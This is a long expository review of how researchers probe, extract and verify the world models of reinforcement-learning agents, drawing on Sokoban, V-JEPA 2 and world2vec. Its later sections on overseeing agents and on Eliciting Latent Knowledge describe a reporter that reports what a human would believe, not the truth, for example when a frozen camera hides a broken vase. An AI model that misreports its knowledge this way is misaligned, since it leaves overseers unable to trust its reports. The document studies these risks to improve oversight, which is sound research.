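Two experiments show how much of the agent's behaviour these channels explain. In one, Taufeeque and colleagues stopped selected channels from carrying information from one step to the next. Blocking all 59 route channels reduced the share of levels solved by 58%. Blocking 37 route channels chosen at random reduced it by 41%, while blocking the 37 non-route channels reduced it by 11%.

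In the other experiment, they changed the channels' values to make the agent take a different action.

| What was changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action | 99–100% |
| Box-movement channels | 86% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53% |
| Probe for box movement | 83% |
| Probe for agent movement | 21% |

The nearly perfect result for the next-action channels is unsurprising because they feed almost directly into the choice of move. The comparison with the probes is more informative. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that a probe also puts weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan, so it finds a predictive representation instead of a causal one. Their results clearly support this for the agent's own movement, but the difference for boxes is small.

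They also used their understanding of the mechanism to change what the agent could do. Although it had trained on 10 × 10 boards, multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40 × 40 level. They found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other trained networks.

The analysis also showed that the route channels do not record length, which high scores would have hidden. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so the agent should prefer short routes. But it usually picks the shorter route only because that route connects to the target first, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer one.

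### Physical quantities in V-JEPA 2

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to much larger models, including three sizes of V-JEPA 2's encoder. They trained linear probes at each layer to distinguish possible videos from impossible ones, such as a video in which an object vanishes. Accuracy was near chance (50%) in the early layers, jumped to about 85–95% around a third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. A transition model that receives only the encoder's output would therefore get features in which this information is harder to read.

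Joseph and colleagues also made videos of a single rolling ball with known motion. Probes could read the ball's speed from the early layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the model. The features for direction overlapped very little with those for judging whether a video was physically possible. Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence that the model does not work like a physics engine, which would reuse a few variables for every task.

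They blocked attention between nearby video patches in the layers where both abilities appear, to find out what the abilities depend on. The ImageNet column is a comparison, since still images contain no motion.

| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78% | 34% |
| Between patches close in space | 0.93 | 62% | 34% |
| Between patches close in time | 0.83 | 52% | 30% |
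| Both, over shorter distances | 0.14 | 62% | 33% |

Local attention therefore matters much more for motion than for recognising still images.

Changing the encoded direction of motion was much harder than reading it. Shifting the activations along a single probe's direction left an average error of more than 80 degrees from the desired direction of motion, close to the 90 degrees expected from random guessing. Joseph and colleagues then trained a series of probes, removing each probe's directions from the activations before training the next. The direction of motion became unreadable after about 40 to 50 probes. Shifting the activations along all the probes' directions together brought the error below half a degree.

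This experiment measured the direction decoded from the altered activations. The study covers only the encoder, so it did not test whether V-JEPA 2 then predicts that the ball will move in the new direction. It also did not examine the transition model that Assran and colleagues added to control a robot.

The high accuracy on impossible events may not carry over to other videos either. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), linear probes on the largest V-JEPA 2 encoder separated possible from impossible events in IntPhys2 only about 58% of the time, but identified a clip's visual style from four options about 98% of the time. Although the two tasks are not directly comparable, the results suggest that probes can recover appearance much more reliably than physical plausibility.

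### Unknown variables and unchecked transitions

Most of these successes come from small games where the experimenters could obtain the true value of every variable. V-JEPA 2 is much larger, but its clearest results also come from simulated videos of one ball. A household robot may need to represent how full a cup is or whether a shelf will hold, and there may be no labels for training probes on these properties. Developers could measure some of them with extra sensors, but they would have to decide in advance which ones matter.

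A probe detects only the features the experimenter chose to look for. If a model encodes the ball, the paddle and a third feature that nobody has thought of, probes for the ball and the paddle won't reveal the third. Taufeeque and colleagues reduced this problem by examining every channel, but they could not interpret 21 of the 96.

Some methods search for features without labels. A sparse autoencoder learns to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and a person then works out what the features represent. Modgil tested a different method on world models, which searches for directions in the latent space that stay nearly constant during a simulation but differ between simulations. In fluid flow without friction, energy and enstrophy (a measure of how strongly the fluid swirls) are constant, so a model that represents them prominently should have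 such directions.

The method worked for some models. In autoencoders trained to reproduce the flow, one of the three steadiest directions had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.86 with enstrophy, compared with 0.38 in an untrained network. Adding a common safeguard against collapse, which spreads out and decorrelates the codes, made enstrophy easier to read with a labelled probe but harder to find without labels. A good probe score therefore doesn't mean an unsupervised search would find the same quantity.

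A JEPA trained to predict the flow failed Modgil's preregistered test of whether its latent state was organised around physical quantities. Another JEPA, trained on artificial dynamics with no physical meaning, gave better readings of enstrophy and the number of vortices. The physical quantities in a latent state may therefore come from the images and the training method, so their presence need not show that the model has learned the physics. These results concern small networks and two-dimensional flow, so they may not apply to larger models.

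Reading the current latent state, even completely, does not verify the transition model. Vakalis found models whose codes contained a robot's speed but which mispredicted the effects of its actions. Vakalis's tests apply the probe to predicted states. On the four-cell grid, similar tests could cover every state and action with 16 comparisons. In a realistic environment, they can cover only a sample, and the agent may later meet situations outside it.

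Reading the weights could in principle cover more cases. The Sokoban kernels apply the same rule at every square, so understanding one kernel shows how the network extends routes across the whole board, even in untested levels. But the researchers could recognise those rules because the network's hidden state has the same grid layout as the game. The latent vector of a model such as DreamerV3 or LeWorldModel has no such layout to guide them.

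## Does imposed structure make a latent model readable?

Researchers often describe latent states as interpretable when training imposes structure on them. Delliaux and colleagues, for example, report an interpretable representation in all their experiments. "Interpretable" can mean that a person knows how latent transitions relate to real ones, that the states form a graph small or regular enough to understand at a glance, or that each coordinate corresponds to a named quantity, such as speed. Action-equivariance guarantees only the first of these.

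### The relabelling argument

Suppose an encoder Z and a transition model T̄ satisfy the action-equivariance condition, Z(T(s, a)) = T̄(Z(s), a), where T is the real transition. Let φ be any invertible function that gives each code a new label, and define a new encoder and transition model:

Z′(s) = φ(Z(s))

T̄′(z, a) = φ(T̄(φ⁻¹(z), a))

The new transition model converts a code to its old label, applies the old transition model, and converts the result to a new label. Applied to the new code of s, it gives:

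T̄′(Z′(s), a) = φ(T̄(Z(s), a)) = φ(Z(T(s, a))) = Z′(T(s, a))

The new pair therefore satisfies the same condition. If the reward predictor also converts codes to their old labels first, the rewards still match, so the new map is a homomorphism if the original was. The condition does not favor a tidy code over a scrambled one.

Training losses also contain a term to prevent collapse, which rules out some relabellings but may leave many others. In the earlier example of the contrastive loss, the codes of the four grid cells lie at the corners of a square. All 24 ways of assigning the cells to the corners have the same loss, because every two corners are far enough apart and the transition model can learn a separate displacement for each cell and action. Only eight are rotations or reflections of the real room, and the other 16 place some neighbouring cells at opposite corners. The loss alone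 therefore doesn't explain the regular grids that van der Pol and colleagues found in 2020. Neural networks probably learn a smooth arrangement more easily than a scrambled one.

### A room with scrambled coordinates

Consider a robot that moves one metre at a time in an open room, with a latent state that is simply its position (x, y). The following relabelling scrambles the position, with angles in radians:

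u = x + 10 sin y

v = y + 10 sin u

No information is lost, since we can recover y = v − 10 sin u and then x = u − 10 sin y. The table shows the robot moving from (1, 1) to a goal at (3, 2).

| | Position (x, y) | Relabelled code (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | (9.41, 1.10) |
| After moving east | (2, 1) | (10.41, −7.36) |
| After moving east | (3, 1) | (11.41, −8.13) |
| After moving north | (3, 2) | (12.09, −2.56) |

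A person looking at the codes would struggle to see that the robot went straight and then turned. The first move east lowers v by 8.46, but the second lowers it by only 0.77. The only visible regularity is that moving east always adds 1 to u, and applying the formula a second time would hide that too.

Value iteration finds the same best plan under either labelling because it uses only the transitions between codes and the reward for each step. If entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the starting state is worth 0.81 in both cases.

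However, the labels matter to a planner that scores actions by distance in latent space, as LeWorldModel's does. The first move east reduces the squared distance to the goal from 5 to 2 in the original coordinates, but increases it from about 21 to 26 in the new ones. To make the same choices, the planner would have to convert the codes back before measuring distances. Rotations and reflections preserve distances, so they don't affect such a planner.

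In one version of their CartPole experiment with the true simulator, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used such a relabelling, giving the planner nonlinearly mixed state variables and a simulator relabelled to match. Linear probes recovered the state poorly even when the transitions were exact, but reward tracked the accuracy of the rollouts rather than the probe's score. A model can therefore be hard to read and still support good planning.

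### What a regular graph shows

Relabelling also leaves the graph of states and transitions unchanged. Someone who knew all the transitions in the scrambled room could redraw the states with neighbours side by side and recover the grid. They would still have to match some states with real observations to find out which direction is north or which state contains the robot's charger.

Such a drawing helps only if the graph is small or regular. The three-state chain for the four-cell grid is easy to follow, but the planning graph that van der Pol and colleagues built has up to 1,024 states, so four actions would give up to 4,096 arrows. Action-equivariance doesn't by itself make the graph smaller, because it also holds for an encoder that gives every state its own code.

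### Narrowing the choice of coordinates

Designers can rule out many relabellings by restricting what each action may change. Delliaux and colleagues use a mask to specify which latent coordinates each action leaves unchanged. If a mask lets east and west change only u, and north and south only v, then u can depend only on x and v only on y. The scrambled code breaks this rule, since moving north changes u from 11.41 to 12.09. The model can still stretch each axis unevenly. The designer must also know what each action affects, and so effectively names the coordinates in advance.

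Choosing the shape of the latent space also leaves some freedom in how states are arranged within it. On Delliaux and colleagues' ring of seven cells, a model could add 4π/7 to the angle at each move instead of 2π/7. It would still visit all seven cells and return to the start, but neighbouring cells would no longer be next to each other on the circle. Their loss penalises long steps, partly to make the latent space easier to visualise, which can favour the 2π/7 arrangement.

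Another restriction is to make an action add the same vector everywhere. If moving east always adds e and moving north always adds n, the code for position (x, y) must be:

c + xe + yn

Here c is the code for position (0, 0). This map is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. In the dot world of Ivashkov and colleagues, where actions behaved almost this way, the codes formed a nearly square grid, rotated relative to the true positions. A single coordinate of such a code may mix x and y, but a linear probe can separate them. In the plane, three labelled positions that aren't on one line are enough to fix the probe, whereas no finite number would be enough if arbitrary relabellings were possible.

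Fixing the transition model narrows the choice further. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021) prove in *Properties from Mechanisms* that when the designer already knows how the hidden properties change, the only ambiguity left in what training can recover comes from the equivariances that the known mechanisms share. The relabelling φ from the earlier derivation remains possible only if relabelling a state and then acting gives the same result as acting and then relabelling. On an endless grid where east adds (1, 0) and north adds (0, 1), only shifts of the whole map pass this test, so the known transitions fix the axes and the scale but leave the origin arbitrary.

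### Recovering the state up to a rotation

These restrictions rely on knowledge of the actions. Identifiability results can instead rely on statistical assumptions about the environment. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove one for LeJEPA, the method that keeps its codes close to a Gaussian distribution. They assume that the environment has N independent hidden variables, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, and that each changes as follows:

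z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old value remains. If the codes have exactly the Gaussian distribution that LeJEPA trains them to match, the average squared distance between consecutive codes is at least 2(1 − ρ)N. Only a rotation or reflection of the true variables reaches this minimum.

The proof shows that nonlinear codes are harder to predict. With ρ = 0.9, a code equal to z has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value, which gives the minimum loss of 0.2 for one variable. The code (z² − 1)/√2 has a correlation of only ρ² = 0.81, so its loss is 0.38. Klindt and colleagues also show that, among the environments they consider, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee. Wang notes in a summary of the theory that if rotations don't affect the objective a planner minimises, optimal plans in the latent space are also optimal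 in the environment.

The assumptions fit few control tasks. A pendulum's velocity determines how its angle changes, so the two don't evolve independently, and a simulated pendulum has no random noise. Das and Chaudhari also found that the codes LeJEPA learns in practice are not isotropic. Klindt and colleagues bound the error when training meets the objectives only approximately, but the bound still depends on the assumptions about the environment.

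Even if the learned state is a perfect rotation of the true variables, each coordinate is still an unknown mixture of them. *DSReg* (2026) therefore distinguishes linear identifiability from recovering individual variables, where each coordinate matches one true variable, though the order and signs may differ. Recovering individual variables comes closer to giving coordinates that a person can name, but the person still has to work out which coordinate is the speed and whether a positive number means left or right.

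### world2vec

In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) try to achieve such guarantees in practice. Their transition model is a velocity field, which takes a latent state and an action and outputs the rate at which the state changes. The model multiplies this rate by the length of a time step and adds the result to the current latent state.

During training, the model predicts 10 to 40 steps ahead, and the loss compares the predicted code at each step with the encoding of the real observation, which penalises errors that build up over a rollout. One version prevents collapse with LeJEPA's Gaussian regulariser and the other with a contrastive term. Both learn from images of random behaviour without rewards and plan towards the code of a goal, as LeWorldModel does.

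Schmidt and colleagues measure agreement between training runs by fitting an affine map from one run's codes to another's and computing R². The table shows the average R² over Pendulum, Reacher and CartPole, followed by the reward on each task out of 1,000.

| Model | Agreement between runs | LRC at 1 second | Pendulum | Reacher | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 43.4% | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
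| TD-MPC2 | 87.5% | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWorldModel | 99.5% | 0.0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec, Gaussian | 96.9% | 96.1% | 434 | 570 | 221 |
| world2vec, contrastive | 95.5% | 97.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

The contrastive version controls Pendulum and Reacher well, but neither version solves CartPole from images. Both solve it, with rewards of about 700 to 850, when they receive nonlinear mixtures of the cart's position and the pole's angle instead. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the images rather than from the planner alone.

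Both changes to training seem to matter. Training the Gaussian version on 20 steps instead of one raised its one-second LRC from 59% to 90% on Pendulum and from 0% to 86% on CartPole. In the contrastive version with 32 latent coordinates, replacing the velocity field with a network that outputs the next code directly lowered agreement between runs from 98.5% to 37.3%. It also lowered the share of the state's variation that a nonlinear probe could recover from 93% to 39%. Imposed structure can therefore make a model easier to probe, but it doesn't show what each coordinate represents.

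The high LRC is weaker evidence than it looks, because training directly reduces the errors that LRC measures, and two of world2vec's four authors, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, also proposed the metric. Schmidt and colleagues add a test in which the predicted code must be closer to the true outcome than to any of 512 alternatives. The two versions pass it 68% and 71% of the time on average, but only about 40% on CartPole. The rewards on Pendulum and Reacher provide more independent support.

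LeWorldModel's LRC of 0% also needs explaining, since Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider reported 96.7% for it on CartPole. Their figure covers 10 steps, or 0.2 seconds, rather than a full second. They also trained the model on a mix of random and expert episodes and had it predict every frame, whereas Schmidt and colleagues used only random episodes and had it predict every fifth frame.

The LeWorldModel in the table's Reacher results was trained on its original dataset but tested on world2vec's episodes. Training it on world2vec's Reacher data instead raised its LRC from 0% to 95.2%. However, its success rate on goals 25 steps ahead fell from 82% to 15%, perhaps because the planner tried action sequences that lead to states rarely found in the random data. The earlier success rates from Maes and colleagues are also for nearby goals, so they cannot be compared with the Reacher reward of 69.

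### Why agreement between runs is not enough

If two training runs produce codes related by an affine map, a probe fitted to one run can be adapted to the other without new labels of the true state, which makes inspection more repeatable. DreamerV3's 43% means that the codes from its runs are often not related by an affine map, though they may still contain the same information in nonlinear forms.

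Agreement doesn't show that the shared code is complete or that its predictions are correct. LeWorldModel has the highest agreement in the table and the lowest LRC. On CartPole, the Gaussian version of world2vec reached 97% agreement in one set of tests, but a nonlinear probe recovered only 39% of the state's variation. The runs consistently learned similar codes, but much of the state was hard or impossible to read from them.

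In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in TD-MPC2 on a pendulum task. They fitted an affine map from the model's codes to observations and compared the model's rollouts with the simulator. In six of seven training settings, the rollouts at 10 steps followed the true path significantly better than the best simple alternative, such as looking up similar recorded states.

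Francisco and colleagues then changed the latent state and compared the effect with that of the corresponding change in the simulator. On their scale, a model that predicts no effect has an error of 1. TD-MPC2's average error was 1.3 to 1.6 at 10 steps and 1.7 to 2.3 at 25 steps. The affine map may have missed dynamics that the model represents nonlinearly, so the result doesn't prove that the model lacks them. But it shows that matching trajectories doesn't confirm that an aligned model responds correctly to interventions.

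### Reading equations from the transition model

Schmidt and colleagues also tried to make the transition model itself readable. They replaced the velocity network with a weighted sum of terms from a fixed library and penalised large weights, which encourages most of them to be close to zero. For two coordinates and terms up to degree 2, the library is:

1, z₁, z₂, z₁², z₁z₂, z₂²

The equation for each coordinate then has at most six terms. An affine relabelling doesn't change a polynomial's degree, so the library can still express the relabelled equations, though it couldn't express the sines in the scrambled room. But the relabelling can increase the number of terms. Suppose x changes at rate xy and y doesn't change. In the coordinates u = x + y and v = x − y, both u and v change at rate (u² − v²)/4, so one term becomes four.

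Schmidt and colleagues tested this method on 71 chaotic systems without actions, using observations that mixed the true variables nonlinearly. It predicted about as well as an ordinary network. Adding random noise to the systems made the codes easier to align with the true state. The median R² of the affine map between them rose from about 0.7 without noise to 0.97 at the highest noise level. This fits the theory's requirement that the state vary in every direction.

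The method can recover recognisable equations, but with considerable help. Schmidt and colleagues assumed they knew the highest degree of each system's equations. They showed the equations of one system, chosen from the ten with the best rollouts because its training runs agreed most closely. To write these equations in the original variables, they fitted an affine map to the true states and removed the small terms. Without measurements of a system's variables, a person would get equations in mixed coordinates and still have to interpret them.

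### The case for mechanistic world models

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, argue that designers should organise the whole model around reusable mechanisms, so that its knowledge is interpretable by construction. Their mechanistic world models consist of variables, a library of mechanisms, and a structure that specifies which mechanisms act on which variables. For example, a model could apply one mechanism for falling, with roles for height and speed, to every ball in a scene. A person who understood that mechanism would know how the model predicts each ball's fall.

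Two pressures during training should lead to such models. Parsimony favours few variables and simple mechanisms, and compositionality favours reusing mechanisms across many environments. In the scrambled room, parsimony would favour the original coordinates over codes that need sines to describe a move east, because in the original coordinates that move adds 1 to x and leaves y unchanged.

Posner and colleagues object to relying on inspection after training mainly because it explains the model and not the world. If a model predicts well without learning the real mechanism, no probe can find that mechanism in it. They cite models that accurately predicted the paths of planets without learning Newtonian mechanics. The Sokoban agent is a partial counterexample, since researchers found reusable rules in it after ordinary reward training. But its architecture applied the same weights at every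 square, so its designers had imposed some of the structure that made those rules visible.

The proposal is still mostly a plan. Posner and colleagues say that no existing system fully implements it, and that no theory establishes when variables and mechanisms can be identified together from incomplete observations. In their comparison, Kipf and colleagues' object-based model discovers variables and some structure but doesn't learn reusable mechanisms. The World2vec paper calls its approach mechanistic, but the system learns one transition model per environment rather than a library of mechanisms. Posner and colleagues also accept that larger predictive models might develop some of these properties without special designs.

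Mechanistic models may also need a person to name their parts. The variable types in the proposal are learned roles that may resemble position or mass but come without labels. A new mechanism could be simple and reusable without matching any concept people already have.

### Hazards that carry no penalty

The smallest graph may be readable because it omits information an inspector needs. Suppose cell B on the four-cell grid contains a glass vase that breaks when the agent enters. The full state records the agent's cell and whether the vase is intact. Breaking the vase doesn't affect rewards or later moves, so an exact homomorphism can still merge A and B, and it can merge the intact and broken versions of every cell, as it did with the lamp.

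The abstract MDP is again the chain from C to {A, B} to G. All its predictions are correct, and the plan "forward, forward" is optimal. However, the lifted policy goes north or east from C with probability ½ each, so it breaks the vase half the time. A person reading the abstract plan couldn't see this. Probes on the abstract state couldn't detect it either, because states where the vase is intact have the same code as states where it is broken.

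If the designer had penalised breaking the vase, the moves north and east from C would have different rewards, and the homomorphism would have to keep them distinct. But a designer who knew about the hazard could include it in the reward. Inspection is most useful for hazards that nobody thought to penalise, and these are the ones a reward-based abstraction can remove.

Requiring the encoder to give every state its own code would keep the vase in the latent state but make the graph larger. Contrastive training may also keep it if the intact and broken versions serve as negatives for each other. The inverse-dynamics loss of Ivashkov and colleagues is less likely to keep it, because the agent's change in position already reveals which action it took. The encoder could also drop a person walking through the room, as it dropped the randomly moving dot.

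An inspector can also work backwards from the abstraction. In a finite MDP with a known state map, the inspector can list every real state that belongs to {A, B} and see that some contain a broken vase. With a learned encoder, the inspector can retrieve recorded observations with nearly the same code and look for differences among them. This reveals the difference in the vase only if the recordings include it both intact and broken.

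## What an opaque world model means for checking an agent

An overseer deciding whether an agent is safe to run has reasons to examine its internal model as well as its behaviour. The model could show how the agent represents its current situation, what it predicts each action will do, and which outcomes it is steering towards. An opaque model may contain all of this information in a form the overseer can't interpret.

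| What the overseer wants to know | Access needed | What opacity blocks |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent believes about the present | The latent state | Matching it to facts such as "the vase is intact" |
| What it expects each action to do | The transition model, run on actions the overseer chooses | Recognising the predicted situation and any errors in it |
| Which outcomes it is steering towards | The planned rollouts, and the rewards, values or goal that rank them | Telling which features of an outcome make it score well |

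"Believes" is shorthand here for information on which the agent's choices depend. Probes and decoders can help identify what the agent believes about present and predicted states, but a transition model alone isn't enough to determine what the agent is trying to achieve. An agent that protects the vase in cell B and one that tries to break it could use the same model. Even a goal image may not be enough to identify the goal, as when the agent switched on the lamp instead of moving to G.

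A developer can inspect the network's internals, but an outside auditor may only be able to give the agent tasks and watch what it does.

### Why a model-free agent raises the same questions

These questions also apply to agents built without a transition model. Such an agent may still rely on predictions spread through its policy or value network, as the Sokoban agent did, but the overseer no longer has a transition model that could predict the effect of a chosen action.

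Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that agents competent at enough multi-step goals must encode the environment's transition probabilities in their policies. By contrast, Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of the world, because the world is its own best model. The 2025 proof applies to finite environments with fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, where every state can be reached from every other. The agent must observe the state and follow a deterministic policy that takes the goal as an input.

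A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching A and then landing in G on the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most:

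|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.9 and an optimal agent (δ = 0), the bound is 0.1 at depth 19 and 0.01 at depth 1,801.

### Extracting the model from behaviour

Richens and colleagues obtain the estimate by watching which goals the agent chooses, without looking inside it. For example, suppose that moving east from A on the four-cell grid reaches G with probability 0.9, and that the agent can leave G. The overseer tells the agent to return to A ten times and move east each time. The agent can aim to reach G either at most r times or more than r times. Each option requires a different first action, so that action reveals the agent's choice.

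| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r successes | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | More than 7 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | More than 8 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most 9 |

An optimal agent switches options at r = 9. Any success rate between about 0.84 and 0.93 would produce the same switch point, and more attempts narrow this range. The overseer repeats the procedure for every transition.

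The theorem does not extend to agents that only pursue goals due at the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy, even if optimal, need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, because the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work.

They also tested the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. The procedure can therefore work on imperfect agents, at least in an environment this small.

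### Extracting the model from values

Letcher and colleagues' method needs more access, because P-learning takes the agent's Q-values, policy and reward functions as input. But the agent only has to learn values for ordinary goals, such as reaching a position. The recovered transitions can also be much more accurate than the Q-values. For the Reacher agent, the normalised squared error was 0.57 for the Q-values and 0.00012 for the transitions.

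With too few goals, however, the result can depend on the overseer's initial guess. Letcher and colleagues prove that when P-learning stores a separate probability for every transition, it converges to the model closest to its starting point among those that fit the Q-values best. If G is the only goal on the four-cell grid and the overseer starts with the swapped model, in which north from C leads to B, P-learning returns that model unchanged. The overseer could then wrongly conclude that the agent holds a false belief.

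Agreement between extracted models is also hard to interpret. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on position goals and another on velocity goals. By squared error, the two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. Letcher and colleagues conclude that agents with different objectives can encode nearly the same model. But P-learning produced both models, so it may have introduced some of the error they share. Running P-learning on exact Q-values would help separate the two explanations.

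A simpler check is to change one thing in the agent's situation and see how its value estimate changes. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) applies this method to a model-free agent in the game Crafter and concludes that the value function forms a world model after long training. A change in value shows that the agent takes the changed feature into account, but not what the agent expects to happen, since many futures can have the same value.

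### Objections to treating the result as an inspectable model

Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem proves that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An overseer could extract an accurate probability from the policy without learning whether it affected the agent's last decision. If the agent also has an explicit transition model, that model could disagree with the one in the policy. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider raise this possibility for TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3.

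The agent may also encode much less than people usually mean by a world model. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose actions at random and to environments that they observe only in part, provided δ is below ½. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent.

This is because the goals in the proof have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually return to A and move east as often as the goal requires. Its only real decision is the first one, for which it needs the transition probability and some arithmetic. An agent could therefore succeed at these goals with a stored list of probabilities and no ability to navigate. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

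Richens and colleagues' procedure estimates the real transition probabilities, but an overseer particularly wants to find where the agent is mistaken. They show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model if its behaviour is nearly optimal according to that model. But to rely on this result, the overseer has to assume that the agent has a model and acts on it consistently, which is part of what the inspection was supposed to establish.

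Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption of uniform competence. They consider deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and the goal. If such a policy isn't optimal, then for any permitted failure rate δ below 1, the agent does worse than δ permits on some sufficiently deep goal. An overseer therefore can't count on getting an arbitrarily accurate model by using ever deeper goals, because such an agent eventually stops meeting the theorem's conditions.

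Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible chance of success depends only on that transition. The certificate gives an error bound for the transition even if the agent is incompetent elsewhere. However, their algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether it lies in the range implied by the agent's choices. An overseer can therefore use it to test an agent in an environment they already understand, but not to learn about an unfamiliar one.

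The probabilities of rare events are especially hard to recover. In Richens and colleagues' test, an optimal agent given 100 attempts at a transition makes the same choices for every probability below about 0.7%. Distinguishing a 0.1% chance of an accident from no chance takes about 700 attempts. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited skill or a limited horizon need not learn unlikely transitions, which include many serious accidents.

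Both extraction methods also require a description of the environment's states. The overseer must be able to state a goal such as "reach G", and P-learning requires a list of the variables that make up the next state. If a robot learns from images and its latent state is opaque, producing this description is much of the work that remains. Letcher and colleagues name auditing tools as future work and have not tested P-learning on very large environments.

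### Guaranteed safe AI

Some safety proposals require a model that people can read from the start. Dalrymple and colleagues' 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI combines an auditable world model, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system satisfies the specification in that model. On the four-cell grid, the specification could be that the vase stays intact, so the verifier would accept the route through A and reject the route through B.

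The grid also shows why the model has to be legible. In the homomorphism that merges A and B and ignores the vase, the specification can't be stated because no abstract state records whether the vase is broken. With an opaque latent state, it may be possible in principle to state the specification, but someone must first find out which codes correspond to a broken vase. If they use a probe for this, any errors in the probe carry over into the proof.

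The main criticism of such a proof is that it applies to the world only if the model is accurate enough. If the model's errors could hide an independent 1% chance of breaking something at each step, a 100-step plan that looks completely safe could have a 63% chance of breaking something. A verifier could allow for the errors by requiring a safety margin, but a large margin would rule out most useful plans.

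Richens and colleagues describe a related obstacle, which is that it is reasonable to expect model-free agents to become more capable faster than people learn to model complex environments. They suggest that their theorem points to a solution, because a capable agent already encodes an accurate model that people could extract. This model would also become more accurate as the agent got better at long tasks, when checking is most needed.

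This would help supply models, but the verifier would still need bounds on their errors. The theorem provides such bounds only for agents that the overseer has already shown to be competent over a suitable set of goals. Rare hazards would be the least certain part of the model. Lu and colleagues' approach could reduce the work by focusing on the transitions a plan relies on, although a safety check also has to cover what happens when the plan goes wrong.

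### Eliciting latent knowledge

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (Christiano et al., 2021) describes an opaque model that may contain information its overseers lack. The aim is to train a second system, called a reporter, to read the model's latent state and answer questions about the world. But the reporter could learn to give the answer a human would believe instead of the answer in the model.

Consider a robot that works in a room where a camera watches the vase. In the training examples the camera works, and people label each example by looking at the picture. One possible reporter reads from the latent state whether the vase is intact. Another works out what a person would conclude from the picture. Both give the same answers throughout training. If the camera later freezes on an old picture and the robot breaks the vase, the reporters disagree:

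| | Vase intact, camera working | Vase broken, camera working | Vase broken, camera frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | Intact | Broken | Intact |
| Reporter that reads the model | Intact | Broken | Broken |
| Reporter that imitates the human | Intact | Broken | Intact |

Adding frozen-camera examples with human labels would make the problem worse, because those labels would be wrong and training would penalise the reporter that gives the true answer. Developers could correct the labels by adding a sensor that detects broken glass, but labels would still be wrong wherever that sensor also failed. A probe trained on human labels is a simple reporter, so a high score on examples that people can judge doesn't show what it will report on examples they can't.

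One criticism of the whole approach is that the model may not contain the answer. It may represent intact and broken vases as the same state, or use features that don't match the categories people use. A reporter trained to output "intact" or "broken" will still output one of them, even if the model doesn't distinguish the two.

Richens and colleagues cite this problem as a reason black-box agents are hard to audit. With their method, the overseer would infer the agent's expectations from its choices between goals instead of training a reporter. An agent that had to keep the real vase intact could not reliably succeed by predicting human opinions.

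Cifuentes's analysis shows why this doesn't fully solve the problem. In the theorem, goals refer to the real state of the environment, even when the agent can't observe it. If goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. An overseer who can judge success only through the camera in effect sets the goal "the camera shows an intact vase", and competence at that goal implies knowledge of what the camera will show, but not necessarily of what happens to the vase. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an overseer could recover in that case.

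### Auditability in robotics

Robot designers face this trade-off when they choose what their models should predict. In their survey of robotic manipulation, Wang and colleagues write that rollouts from latent models take less compute to generate and search than video, but are harder to audit. A latent state may contain exactly what the training objective needs and omit the variables that a person or a verifier would use to judge whether a prediction is plausible.

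Other representations make some errors easier to see. For example, another program can score a predicted image. Models that predict three-dimensional shapes make it easier to notice when one object passes through another, but they need depth sensors or several cameras.

How well we can audit an agent also depends on whether it exposes its predictions before it acts. Wang and colleagues distinguish systems that combine prediction and action in one network from those that pass an explicit plan to a separate controller. In a combined system, the predicted future may never appear as a separate output. In that case, we can't tell from better performance whether the robot reasons about consequences or has just learned more useful features from the prediction task.

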